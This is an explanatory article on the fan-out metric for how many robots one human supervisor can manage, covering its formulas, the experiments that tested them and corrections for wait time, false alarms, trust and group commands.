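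The test that Crandall and colleagues published in 2005 deals with this. Each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the supervisor to interact with all the others:

Neglect time of each robot ≥ sum of the interaction times of all the other robots

For N identical robots, this becomes NT ≥ (N − 1) × IT, which is the fan-out formula again. For a mixed team, the two rules can disagree. Here is a made-up team of four, with times in minutes:

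| Robot | Neglect time | Interaction time | Attention demand | Interaction time of the other three | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.17 | 7 | Passes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 0.43 | 6 | Fails |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.25 | 7 | Fails |
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 0.10 | 7 | Passes |

The demands add up to about 0.95, so under the 2003 rule the supervisor has just enough time. But if each robot gets one visit per round, robot 2 must wait 6 minutes while the supervisor helps the others, and it can wait only 4. Robot 3 also falls short, by a minute. Visiting the robots that need help sooner more often doesn't solve the problem. If the supervisor visits them in the order 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 4, then robots 2, 3 and 4 all get help in time, but robot 1 has to wait 12 minutes and can wait only 10. No other order works either.

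In other cases, the 2005 test is too strict, because it assumes that the supervisor visits every other robot before returning to the first. Suppose three robots each need 2 minutes of attention, and A can be left for 2 minutes while B and C can be left for 10. A fails the test because B and C together need 4 minutes. But if the supervisor repeats the order A, B, A, C, then A waits only 2 minutes between visits and B and C wait 6, so no robot is left too long. A team that passes the test can always be run in the order it assumes, at least on paper, but a team that fails may still be manageable in a different order.

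If a team fails the test, the supervisor can also keep every robot and accept worse performance from some of them, because the times depend on the threshold. In the team of four, stretching robot 2's neglect time to 6 minutes and robot 3's to 7 would be enough to pass, if their interaction times stayed the same. Crandall and colleagues used the test this way to predict how well teams would do. From the combinations of thresholds that passed, they chose the one with the best expected performance for the whole team.

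### Assumptions behind the formulas

All of these results depend on conditions that real teams meet only in part:

- The robots are independent. For Crandall and colleagues, this means that no robot can do another's job and that no robot's performance depends on another's. There also has to be enough work to go round. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a field with only two targets, where a third robot has nothing to add however little attention it needs.
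- Average times are good enough. Suppose the robots in the example run alone for 5 minutes half the time and for 15 minutes the other half. The average is still 10, but a supervisor who visits six of them in a fixed rotation finds some that stopped long ago and interrupts others that were doing fine. On average, only 4.75 of the six are working.
- The supervisor attends to one robot at a time. If a single command can send five robots to the same place, the supervisor can run more of them than the formula gives.
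- No robot waits for help. Nehme and Cummings spell out what this requires: requests arrive one after another, the supervisor meets each of them at once, is never idle while a vehicle needs attention, and always turns to the right one. When Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added wait times, the predicted number of aircraft fell by up to 67%.

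The formulas also treat interaction time as fixed, whatever the size of the team. Olsen and Goodrich doubted this from the start. They expected the effort of finding a robot that needs help to grow with the number of robots, perhaps in direct proportion, and faster if the supervisor looks for the best one to help.

Even a small effect of this kind lowers fan-out. Suppose each robot adds 6 seconds to every interaction, on top of the original 2 minutes. With five robots, an interaction takes 2.5 minutes, and 10/2.5 + 1 = 5, so the supervisor can run five robots instead of six. The loss is greater for robots with longer neglect times. Doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes would have raised fan-out from 6 to 11, but with the extra seconds it reaches only about 8. To get the rest of the benefit, the designer would also have to make it quicker to look over the team and choose a robot.

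## Does the fan-out equation predict how many robots a person can run?

The fan-out equation only roughly predicts how many robots a person can run. It has been better at showing which of two designs lets a supervisor run more robots. To test the equation, researchers must compare the calculated fan-out with a separate measurement, and the two ways of measuring it can give different results.

### Two ways to measure fan-out

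Trying robot teams of different sizes shows where results stop improving, which Olsen and Wood call the fan-out plateau. Adding robots beyond that point may make results worse. If the plateau might lie between 4 and 12 robots, Olsen and Wood estimated that finding it would take eight runs, plus many repeats to average out differences between people and between tasks.

Counting the active robots in an oversized team is quicker, but the count includes every robot that passes a simple test of progress, such as moving towards its goal. It does not show whether the extra robots speed up the job.

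Olsen and Wood used the count. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) credits them with finding a plateau at about eight robots, but their paper only sketches a plateau to explain the idea. The 2014 paper also reports that some tasks have no plateau, at least with large swarms of simple robots.

### When the task sets the limit

Either measurement can come out too low if the work runs out while the supervisor could still handle more robots. Olsen and Goodrich call this task saturation. It happens when there are fewer targets than robots or too little room for the robots to work.

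Olsen and Wood ran into the second problem in their early tests, in which simulated robots searched a maze. All the robots started in the top left corner, so only a few could get to the edge of the unexplored area at once. Once those few had left the corner, people tended to keep working with them and leave the rest behind. Nobody used the system for more than two hours, which left no time to teach them how to bring the other robots forward. Olsen and Wood solved the problem by spreading the robots around the edge of the maze, although they admitted this was less realistic for a search.

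Olsen and Wood also tried showing people the whole maze from the start. This changed the task, though they had intended only to change the interface. People who could see the whole maze only had to plan routes to the targets, while those who couldn't see unvisited areas had to survey the whole maze, after which touching the targets they had found was trivial. The visible maze saturated much sooner, so they used hidden mazes for all their later tests.

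Some saturation remained even then. Over 18 runs with the most capable robots, the number of active robots rose at the start and then fell as people found the targets, so the average over a whole run is lower than the number people handled at the busiest point.

### The robot races

Olsen and Wood's main experiments used randomly generated mazes. To keep the difficulty constant, they fixed the size of the maze, the density of obstacles and the number of targets, and had the software check that robots could reach every target. A run ended when robots had touched all the targets.

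The supervisor controlled every robot in the same way, by dragging a small square to the place where it should go. The robots differed only in how they dealt with obstacles:

- The simple robot drove straight at the square and stopped at the first obstacle.
- The bouncing robot bounced off obstacles for as long as it could get closer to the square. It never backed up, so dead ends trapped it.
- The planning robot could see all obstacles within a certain radius and planned a path around them. It avoided small dead ends but not those larger than its radius.

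Olsen and Wood first paid students to take part one at a time. Several took the money without trying to work quickly, and on video they were clearly running fewer robots than they could have. So Olsen and Wood instead held races between eight people in a room with identical workstations and mazes. The first three to finish each race won cash prizes. Fan-out was much higher in the races and varied less from person to person.

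In the first competition, eight people each ran eight races, two with simple robots and three with each of the other two types, for a total of 64. Each race had 18 robots and 10 targets. The second competition used mazes with fewer obstacles. The third restored the original obstacle density but cut the screen resolution from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so people had to scroll to see the whole maze.

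| Competition | Robot | Mean fan-out | Interaction effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: 35% obstacles | Simple | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| | Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| | Planning | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| 2: 22% obstacles | Simple | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| | Bouncing | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| | Planning | 9.09 | 2.69 |
| 3: 35% obstacles, small screen | Simple | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| | Bouncing | 2.47 | 3.47 |
| | Planning | 3.97 | 3.63 |

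Interaction effort is activity time divided by fan-out. Olsen and Wood reasoned that it should depend on the interface, which was the same for all three robots. If the equation holds, effort should be the same for all three, however long each robot can run between commands.

In the first competition, effort was nearly constant, varying by only about 10% across the three types of robot. The planning robot's activity time was 3.3 times the simple robot's (14.42 compared with 4.36), and its fan-out was 3.5 times as high. In the easier mazes, activity time and fan-out rose for every type of robot, and Olsen and Wood again found no statistically significant difference in effort. The small screen raised effort by 46% for the simple robot, 25% for the bouncing robot and 26% for the planning robot, as expected from a worse interface.

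### How strong is this evidence?

Olsen and Wood calculated effort from the equation they were testing, by dividing activity time by fan-out. Any pair of measurements would have given some value for effort, so no result for a single type of robot could have contradicted the equation. The experiment could only check whether effort stayed constant across robots.

A made-up run shows what the value means. Suppose a supervisor gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, and each one keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds on average. The robots move for 3,000 seconds in total, so on average five are moving at any moment. Effort is then 15/5 = 3 seconds, which is also the average time between commands (600/200). This isn't a coincidence:

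Activity time / average number of active robots = length of run / number of commands

In the first competition, people gave commands at about the same rate whichever robots they had, roughly one every three seconds if Olsen and Wood's times are in seconds. This is informative because people could have slowed down when their robots needed less help, but it doesn't show that they spent those three seconds interacting with a robot. A bored student who gives a command every six seconds would have twice the measured effort of a keen one who gives a command every three seconds with the same interface, which is why the prizes mattered.

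The lack of a significant difference is also weak support, because the data may have been too noisy to detect one. In the easier mazes, effort was 26% higher for the bouncing robot than for the planning robot, but the difference was not significant. Yet Olsen and Wood took increases of 25% and 26% on the small screen as signs of a worse interface. If gaps that large can arise by chance, those two increases are not very convincing either. The small screen did raise effort for all three robots, though, and the 46% increase for the simple robot is harder to put down to chance.

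### Where effort did not stay constant

On the small screen, effort was significantly higher for the simple robot than for the other two. Its fan-out was barely above 1, so people were working with one robot almost all the time. Olsen and Wood observed that they mostly entered commands and planned very little. With the other robots, people spent more time planning. Effort combines these activities in one number, and scrolling probably slows entering commands more than thinking.

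Olsen and Wood then ran a fourth competition in the original mazes, changing only the robots' speed, since faster robots have shorter activity times.

| Robot | Speed | Mean fan-out | Interaction effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 3.05 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.09 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| Bouncing | 3 | 4.44 | 3.51 |
| Bouncing | 6 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Bouncing | 9 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
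| Bouncing | 12 | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| Bouncing | 15 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

For the bouncing robots, effort was about 40% higher at the slowest speed, where people kept the most robots going. Olsen and Wood attribute this to supervisors spending longer looking over their robots and switching between them when more are active. Olsen and Goodrich add that the supervisor has to remember what each robot is doing, and that short-term memory holds only a few items.

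This explanation doesn't fit the fastest simple robots. People could not keep even one of them moving all the time, so there should have been very little monitoring to do, but effort went up. Olsen and Wood concluded that the nature of the interaction changes when fan-out is very low and the equation does not fully capture this.

A designer who assumes that effort is constant will therefore predict the wrong fan-out. For example, effort measured on the fastest bouncing robots (2.53) gives a fan-out of 13.54/2.53, or about 5.4, for the slowest ones, but the measured value was 4.4.

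The speed test also raises the possibility that the nearly constant effort in the first competition was partly a coincidence. People kept more planning robots going than simple ones, which should have increased monitoring. But the planning robots also solved more problems by themselves, which should have saved the supervisor some thinking. These two effects may have roughly cancelled out.

### Predicting the results of three-robot teams

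Crandall and colleagues avoided the circularity by using measurements from one group of people to predict the results of another. The first group was 13 volunteers, aged from 13 to over 50, who had never driven the robots. They used point-to-point control, in which the supervisor gives the robot one instruction per junction, and region-of-interest control, in which the supervisor drops a marker on the map and the robot finds its own way there, exploring if necessary.

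Each volunteer did six five-minute sessions, again with a second robot and arithmetic problems as distractions. From these sessions, Crandall and colleagues drew neglect and recovery curves for mazes at three levels of complexity, which depended on the number of dead ends.

They then predicted results for every possible mix of the two schemes in a team of three robots. For each mix, they looked for the best average performance one supervisor could maintain, as a percentage of what perfect robots would achieve. Crandall and colleagues explain in their 2003 report how they converted this percentage into a completion time. They applied it to the robots' top speed, so 50% meant half that speed, and divided the average distance one robot had to cover by the resulting speed.

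A second group of 24 people (23 according to the 2003 report) then ran the three-robot teams. The map always showed three goals, and any robot could collect any of them. A new goal appeared whenever a robot collected one, and the session ended after nine. Each combination of team and complexity had 9 to 15 runs.

The predicted and actual times agreed closely in the simplest mazes. Teams with more region-of-interest robots generally finished sooner, as predicted, and the four teams ranked in almost the predicted order. But in more complex mazes, teams with two or three point-to-point robots finished much sooner than predicted.

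These teams needed the most attention, and people coped by parking robots in different parts of the maze and waiting for a goal to appear near one of them. Crandall and colleagues call this a "zone defense". If no goals appeared in a robot's zone, people ignored that robot and worked with the others.

The prediction method could not allow for this because it assumed that each robot had its own goal to find, as in the first group's sessions, so a parked robot counted as achieving nothing. In the second group's task, a parked robot was useful because it might be the closest one to the next goal.

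The method did give some warning, because in the cases it got wrong, it had predicted that two robots would do as well as three. Crandall and colleagues suggest that it can identify when a supervisor is overloaded. They also argue that it is accurate enough to choose the best mix of robots, and the rankings support this. The evidence for the times is weaker, because each condition had few runs and, as they acknowledge, the results were not statistically significant. Since every team had three robots, the study could not show how many a person can run.

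### Predicting the best team size

Crandall and Cummings tested this directly in 2007. Twelve people ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots and had eight minutes to bring objects out of a maze. When a robot reached an object, the supervisor had to find a city on a map before the robot could pick it up. The map search stood in for work such as identifying an object on video. Any robot still in the maze at the end was lost, and the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

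People collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but eight robots brought no further gain. They also lost more robots with teams of six or eight than with smaller teams. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a robot is worth compared with an object.

They then checked whether the usual methods would have given this answer. Counting active robots gave about four when people had eight robots, which is reasonable. The count was lower with smaller teams, because this method works only when there are more robots than the supervisor can use.

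The estimate from NT / IT + 1 also rose almost linearly with team size, even though the equation uses times for individual robots. It rose because neglect time did. People with few robots kept changing the robots' routes. With more robots, they tended to leave each one alone until it reached its goal, and they sent robots deeper into the maze, which took longer. The equation gave an answer in the right range only when the measurements came from teams of six or eight robots, so measurements from two robots would give the wrong answer to someone deciding whether to buy four more.

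Interaction time hardly changed, and was about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. Crandall and Cummings measure the time spent choosing a robot separately, so their interaction times probably leave out much of the extra work of running more robots. This may explain the apparent conflict with Olsen and Wood's finding that effort rises with the number of active robots.

They also tried the method from the three-robot study, which accounts for performance as well as time. It gave a best team size of five from the six-robot sessions and three from all the others. These estimates depended less on team size, but most were too low.

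In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built a mixed-reality headset display for supervising simulated drones that inspect buildings, and used the equation to decide which team sizes to test. Unlike Olsen and Wood, they timed interactions separately in trial runs. Relaunching a drone after charging took about 5 seconds, flying one by hand after a problem such as GPS loss took 38, and planning a new route took 51. From these times and how often they expected each interaction, they estimated that a drone would need about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6.

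Six experienced drone pilots then ran 5, 10 and 15 drones for seven minutes at a time. The buildings had 532 inspection points in total.

| Drones | Points covered per drone | Points covered in total | Share of all points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 39.6 | 198 | 37% |
| 10 | 38.2 | 382 | 72% |
| 15 | 32.1 | 482 | 91% |

The total kept rising beyond 10.6 drones, with no plateau in this range. Output per drone fell with 15 drones, but much of that drop could be due to task saturation rather than the supervisor reaching a limit. There were only 532 points to cover, so 15 drones could not have averaged more than 35.5 each, however well the pilots did.

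Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound and 5 to 10 as the practical range, partly because pilots knew less about what their drones were doing as the fleet grew. The pilots' average score on questions about drone status fell from 0.86 with 5 drones to 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15.

The calculated fan-out also depends on how much the pilots try to do. With 15 drones, they intervened less and relied more on the autopilot. One pilot said that with a large fleet he prioritized keeping everyone safe and had little capacity left for improving the routes. Route planning accounts for about half of the attention in Xu and colleagues' calculation, and leaving it out would raise the fan-out from 10.6 to about 22.

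The fan-out equation seems to overestimate how many robots a person can run. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports this error in the older fan-out models and finds that a model separating the robot's ability from the supervisor's habits of attention was more accurate in three experiments.

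## Why do people manage fewer machines than the equation says?

The fan-out equation assumes that a supervisor goes to each robot as soon as it needs help, never goes to one that doesn't, and knows how long each one can work alone. Supervisors do none of these perfectly, so they run fewer robots than the equation predicts. Several researchers have tried to adjust the equation to account for this.

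### Waiting for help

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, the journal version of the paper on wait times mentioned earlier, add wait time (WT) to interaction time:

FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The earlier robot needs 2 minutes of attention and then runs alone for 10, which gives a fan-out of 6. If it also waits 3 minutes for help each time, the fan-out falls to 10/(2 + 3) + 1 = 3.

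If two robots need help at once, one may have to wait because people can solve only one complex problem at a time. A robot may also wait because the supervisor hasn't noticed its problem. Cummings and Mitchell call this a loss of situation awareness (the supervisor's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next). Supervisors can lose it when they have too much to do, or so little that they get bored or complacent. The resulting delay can last from seconds to minutes.

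Neglect time and interaction time can both come from tests of a single robot, but queueing time can't, because a lone robot never has to queue. The more robots there are, the more often two of them need help at once. To see how quickly queues grow, suppose the example robot's running times and repair times vary at random around their averages of 10 and 2 minutes, with short times more common than long ones (an exponential distribution). The supervisor notices every problem immediately and deals with them in order. Standard queueing theory then gives these averages:

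| Robots supervised | Wait for help (minutes) | Fan-out with this wait time | Robots not waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 6.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| 8 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 5.6 |

The predicted fan-out depends heavily on the size of the team used to measure wait times. It falls from about five robots when waits are measured with two robots to about two when they are measured with eight. The prediction matches the actual team size only at four robots. Anyone using the formula to choose a team size would therefore need wait times from teams of several sizes, or a model of the queue like this one.

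Queues also sharply lower the fan-out that the formula gives. While one robot waits, the supervisor is helping another, so the same minutes count as wait time for the first and interaction time for the second. In the table, a supervisor with eight robots has more of them working than a supervisor with four, even though the formula gives the larger team a fan-out of only 2.4. Whether the reduction is too large depends on what happens to a robot while it waits. A rover in a field can stand still. Cummings and Mitchell were mainly thinking of aircraft, where a long wait could cause the whole system to fail, and they also mention underwater vehicles, which can be in extreme danger while waiting at the surface. They present the formula as a more cautious upper limit, not as an exact prediction.

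The formula makes more sense for unnoticed problems. If the supervisor sits idle for 3 minutes before noticing that a robot has stopped, no other robot gets help during that time. Each robot then takes up 5 of every 15 minutes of the supervisor's time, which gives a fan-out of 3.

Designers can also shorten queues by changing when robots ask for help. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), a robot that detects a possible problem decides whether to join the queue for the supervisor or stay out of it, which is called balking. Letting robots balk reduced the team's total idle time by up to 68% compared with making every robot join a first-come, first-served queue. But it can only help with problems that the robots detect themselves.

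### An experiment with four drones

Cummings and Mitchell measured these waits in a simulation with 12 participants aged 20 to 42. Nine were military officers or in officer training, and nine had some flying experience, but none had operated drones in service. Each participant supervised four identical drones on a mission to destroy air defences and answered occasional questions from a simulated commander.

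The drones took off with their targets and routes already planned. The supervisor watched their progress and changed the plans when something unexpected happened, such as a new danger area appearing on the map. In most versions of the system, the supervisor also had to give the commands to arm and fire weapons.

Cummings and Mitchell compared four levels of decision support, with three people using each:

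- Manual: a text table listed each drone's targets and deadlines, and what the supervisor should do next.
- Passive: a coloured timeline showed the same information, which made it easier to compare the drones' schedules.
- Active: the timeline also highlighted upcoming periods when several drones would need the supervisor at once, and the computer suggested ways to avoid them.
- Superactive: the timeline had no suggestions, but the computer armed and fired the weapons itself unless the supervisor vetoed this within 30 seconds. This corresponds to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

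After 90 to 120 minutes of training, each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a new plan and one with 13. The software used mouse clicks and time stamps to calculate how long the drones waited.

| Measure | When the software counted it | Mean (seconds) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interaction | From selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 | 57.6 |
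| Queue | While a drone waited for a supervisor who was helping another and then came straight to it | 35.0 | 43.4 |
| Unnoticed problem | While a drone needed attention and the supervisor was not doing any task | 263.7 | 239.7 |

Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of the total across these three categories in sessions with less replanning and 72% in sessions with more. Typically, a supervisor forgot to arm and fire at a target, leaving the drone circling, or didn't redirect a drone that was flying into a danger area.

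Some of this time may have been silent thinking rather than inattention, because the software counted a problem as unnoticed whenever the supervisor was inactive. Counting that time as thinking wouldn't change the predicted fan-out, because thinking is part of interaction time and the formula adds interaction time to wait time. But it would change what a designer should do, because a louder alarm helps a supervisor who has missed a problem but not one who is already trying to solve it.

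Including these waits lowered the predicted fan-out for the sessions with more replanning by 36% to 67%, depending on the decision support. The smallest drop, 36%, was for the superactive version, where the computer did the arming and firing but supervisors still failed to notice some problems.

The active version was meant to keep supervisors from being overloaded, but it seems to have had the opposite effect. When there was a lot of replanning, its drones queued as long as with the manual version and significantly longer than with the superactive version. People using the active version could not effectively control even the four drones they had, according to the revised formula.

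Cummings and Mitchell blame the way people used the scheduling advice. When they had nothing else to do, they became fixated on removing the busy periods that the computer had predicted. The computer would suggest asking for a later deadline at one target, but moving that deadline could change the drone's arrival time at every later target, which sometimes created new conflicts to fix. While people tried to perfect the schedule, they lost track of what the drones were currently doing. Most of the queueing came late in the sessions, when several difficult replans were waiting at once.

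With only three people at each level, one unusually slow person could have produced much of this result. Cummings and Mitchell acknowledge that the small sample limits how far the findings generalize. They also describe queues as significantly longer with the active version than with the passive one, but that difference (p = 0.074) does not meet their own standard of 0.05. The explanation about scheduling advice is plausible because it is based on what people did, but it needs a larger study.

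The experiment shows how much the measured waits lower the calculated fan-out, but it could not test whether the lower figure was right, because everyone supervised four drones. To test that, Cummings and Mitchell would have had to vary the number of drones and see where performance suffered.

### False alarms

A supervisor can also lose time by going to a robot that doesn't need help. *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Elara, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) revises fan-out to include the extra demands of these false alarms. Its tests used real and virtual humanoid robots that played soccer, some under remote control and some partly autonomous, and predicted fan-out dropped significantly in every case.

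Adding any extra demand to the calculation lowers the result, so a drop was expected. Its size depends on how often false alarms happen and how long each one takes. Elara (2011), in *Towards quantifying false alarms for effective human robot interactions*, defines two measures, false alarm time and false alarm demand, and extends the approach to teams whose robots either work independently or cooperate.

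False alarms can also reduce fan-out. Suppose that once during each of the example robot's 10-minute runs, the supervisor spends a minute checking a false alarm while the robot keeps working. The robot now takes 3 minutes of attention in every 12, so its fan-out falls from 6 to 4.

This makes it hard to deal with unnoticed problems just by adding alarms. In the earlier example, 3 minutes of unnoticed waiting reduced fan-out to 3. Suppose a sensitive alarm removes all of that waiting but also goes off when nothing is wrong. Fan-out rises to 4 with one false alarm per run, returns to 3 with two, and falls to 2.4 with three, which is worse than having no alarm. A supervisor who gets that many false alarms may also start to ignore them, and then real problems will go unnoticed again.

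### Trust

Supervisors who don't trust a robot may check on it even when there is no alarm. If they give it only short tasks, its neglect time gets shorter. If they instead give it a long task but keep watching, its neglect time looks unchanged, but they can't spend that time on anything else.

*A Novel Approach for Performance Assessment of Human-Robotic Interaction* treats trust as something that directly influences both the time a person spends interacting with a robot and the time they spend on it indirectly. Amine, Aldilati and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR*, describe a formula for this by Saleh and colleagues. It adds an indirect part to attention demand:

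RAD = direct interaction + NT × (1 − trust)

Saleh and colleagues estimate trust from the size of the robot's faults, its productivity, and awareness, then sort the result into one of five levels, from very low (0.1) to very high (0.9). In the formula, a supervisor whose trust is 0.7 spends 30% of the robot's neglect time attending to it anyway.

The formula, as Amine and colleagues present it, adds a share of time to an amount of time. The direct part is the ordinary attention demand, which is a share, while the second part is an amount, so the result depends on the units. For the example robot with trust at 0.7, the formula gives 1/6 + 3, or about 3.2, if the times are in minutes, which is more than three times all the attention the supervisor has. If the times are in seconds, it gives about 180.

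It is easy to repair by adding the two amounts of time first and then dividing by the length of the whole cycle:

RAD = (IT + NT × (1 − trust)) / (IT + NT)

For the example robot, this version gives:

| Trust | Minutes spent watching during each 10-minute run | Attention demand | Fan-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low (0.1) | 9 | 92% | 1.1 |
| Low (0.3) | 7 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Medium (0.5) | 5 | 58% | 1.7 |
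| High (0.7) | 3 | 42% | 2.4 |
| Very high (0.9) | 1 | 25% | 4.0 |

These figures depend on the assumption that a trust score of 0.7 means watching the robot for 30% of the time, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Because the scale stops at 0.9, even the most trusting supervisor gets a fan-out of 4 instead of 6. Measuring how long people watch the robot would be more convincing.

In the formula, more trust is also always better, because it lowers attention demand. But a supervisor who trusts a robot too much will leave it alone after it has stopped, so the time saved on watching becomes wait time.

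Amine and colleagues left trust out of the attention demand they reported for their own system, though their experiment suggests why it might matter. Ten people each directed two simulated delivery robots while doing a jigsaw puzzle. They commanded the robots either by voice, through Amazon's Alexa, or with a keyboard and mouse.

| Average per run | Voice | Keyboard and mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
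| Interaction time (seconds) | 111 | 175 |
| Neglect time (seconds) | 142 | 59 |
| Attention demand | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Puzzle pieces solved | 13 | 8 |

Voice control gave people 2.4 times as much neglect time as the keyboard and mouse, but they solved only about 1.6 times as many puzzle pieces. They solved about 8 pieces per minute of neglect time with the keyboard and mouse, and between 5 and 6 with voice control. They may have spent some of the extra time watching the robots or listening for Alexa's replies. This would fit with participants' ratings, from which Amine and colleagues found that people still needed to build confidence and trust in voice control. The lower rate could also be because some jigsaw pieces are harder to place than others.

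Amine and colleagues also calculate fan-out differently, dividing total task time by attention demand. This gives 578 seconds for voice control and 314 seconds for keyboard and mouse, which are times, not numbers of robots. The usual formula gives fan-outs of about 2.3 and 1.3.

### How long the supervisor thinks a robot can manage

A supervisor who distrusts or overtrusts a robot misjudges how long it can work alone. Perkins and colleagues model this by splitting neglect time into the robot's ability and the supervisor's estimate of it. The robot's ability sets an upper bound on fan-out, which they call potential fan-out. Actual fan-out falls further below this bound as the gap between the supervisor's estimate and the robot's ability grows.

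The ordinary fan-out formula, which is not Perkins and colleagues' own model, can illustrate the effect of an estimate that is too high or too low. The example robot can work alone for 10 minutes, so a supervisor who knows this can keep six of them working.

Suppose the supervisor thinks the robots can work alone for only 4 minutes and always returns to each one by then. If each visit takes 2 minutes, the supervisor can fit only three robots into each 6-minute round. Any other robots go unused, but the supervisor is busy the whole time and may feel that no one could handle more than three.

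Now suppose the supervisor thinks the robots can work unattended for 16 minutes. The supervisor visits each robot every 18 minutes, and the robot works for 12 of those minutes and stands still for 6. On average, four of the six robots are working. The supervisor has 6 minutes free in each round and probably feels that everything is under control.

Errors of the same size can have different effects. In this example, coming back 6 minutes early halves the number of robots at work, while coming back 6 minutes late reduces it by a third. The late supervisor could make up the loss by adding three robots, which would fill the supervisor's free time and bring the average number working back to six. That might work well if robots are cheap and can stand still safely. But for an aircraft running low on fuel, coming back late is much worse than coming back early.

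The example also shows why a more capable robot doesn't always help. If the robots could work alone for 20 minutes, a supervisor who returns after 4 could still run only three of them. Showing the supervisor how long the robots can work alone would help more. This fits one of the main findings of Perkins, that the number of agents a person can supervise depends on how well their way of dividing attention matches what the agents can do, not just on the agents' autonomy.

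Mixing the two parts of neglect time can make the older equation greatly overestimate how many robots a person can manage. If a researcher measures neglect time as how long supervisors stay away from a robot, and they stay away for 22 minutes, the equation gives (22 + 2)/2 = 12 robots. But the robot was working for only 10 of those minutes, so the true limit is still six. Leaving the robot idle for longer would raise the estimate further. Something like this may have happened in Crandall and Cummings's experiment, where neglect time and predicted fan-out both rose as people got more robots to look after.

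### Measuring the supervisor's estimate

To apply this model, researchers need to know how long the robot *could* have worked without the supervisor stepping in, and what the supervisor expected. *A Human Multi-Agent Teaming Testbed* (Perkins, Sevil and Johnson, 2025) describes two simulations designed to measure both. They are based on escape rooms, where players have to find clues and open locks before time runs out.

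In the first version, the player directs a team of identical robots to collect coloured letters that serve as keys and take them to the right locks. Opening one lock can reveal the keys to others. A player who stayed with one robot would not finish in time, so they have to leave it working and move on to the next.

While giving a robot its instructions, the player estimates how long it will work by itself. After that, the overall view shows only the robot's projected path, based on that estimate, and a timer counting down to its expected finish. Because the robot's real movements are hidden, players can't watch one robot while the software records them as interacting with another, or with none.

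The robots in this version travel in straight lines with nothing in their way. The software can calculate how long each one can work alone from its speed, the distance it has to travel and the time it needs to handle a key.

The second version is more like a real job. It has walls, other traffic that can block a robot's way, and closed doors with keys behind them. The robots can plan routes, search rooms and work through a list of tasks. In some trials they also message the player, for example to report that they have no task or can't find a path.

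Traffic makes it harder to estimate how long a robot could have kept going. If a player interrupts a robot that is still working, the software adds the time the robot has already worked to the time it would need to finish its projected path. The software would record 8 minutes for a robot that has worked for 3 minutes and has 5 minutes of its route left. This assumes that the robot would not have had to find a new route, so Perkins and colleagues note that the calculation may need adjusting where traffic is heavy.

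This calculation deals with one of the problems Olsen and Wood had with neglect time, because it includes the part of the run that a supervisor cuts off by stepping in early.

The design may make players' estimates look more important than such estimates usually are. In most jobs, a supervisor can glance at a screen and see that a robot has stopped, or can change their mind about how long it needs. Here, players can't see the robots' real progress in the first version, and the timers remind them of their own estimates, so they may follow these estimates more closely than supervisors normally would. The simulations also count a robot as performing acceptably whenever it is doing anything, so a robot carrying the wrong key counts the same as one carrying the right one.

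### How well does the new model predict?

The follow-up study *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) tested the models in a new domain with more uncertainty in the surroundings, the robots' behaviour and people's interactions with them. The new model was again more accurate than the older ones. After correction for measurement error, its predictions also stayed within a fixed limit, which the older models don't have.

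The new model should predict a supervisor's results better, partly because it uses what that supervisor expects as well as what the robot can do. It is useful for explaining why a team got less done than expected. It is less useful for planning a new team, because the planner would have to guess how accurate the future supervisors' estimates will be. The planner could still calculate the upper bound from the robots alone.

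The corrections also overlap. A supervisor who overestimates how long a robot can run unattended will leave it waiting after it stops, which Cummings and Mitchell would count as wait time. One who underestimates this time will make unnecessary visits, which are very similar to false alarms and to the extra watching in Saleh and colleagues' formula. Applying all of these corrections to the same team would subtract some of the lost time twice and give a fan-out that is too low.

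### Commanding robots in groups

The formulas so far all assume that the supervisor deals with one robot at a time. Perkins extended the new model to supervisors who command agents in groups, and found that it accurately captured performance with both individual and group commands. Group commands were necessary for running large teams, but they made it harder for the supervisor to see what individual agents were doing and to direct them.

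If a supervisor can instruct three of the example robots with one 2-minute command, and all three then work for 10 minutes, the supervisor can at best run six groups, or 18 robots instead of six.

But robots in a group rarely need help at the same time. Suppose their running times vary at random, as in the queueing example. Each robot still works for 10 minutes on average, but the first stop in a group of three comes after only about 3 minutes and 20 seconds on average. A supervisor who returns to a group as soon as one robot stops can run about 2.7 groups, or eight robots, only two more than with individual commands.

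The supervisor could instead leave every group alone for the full 10 minutes and keep all 18 robots. But nearly two thirds of a group's robots would have stopped by the time the supervisor returned to it, and the supervisor would have to work out which ones and why.

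## Do these measures capture workload or only time?

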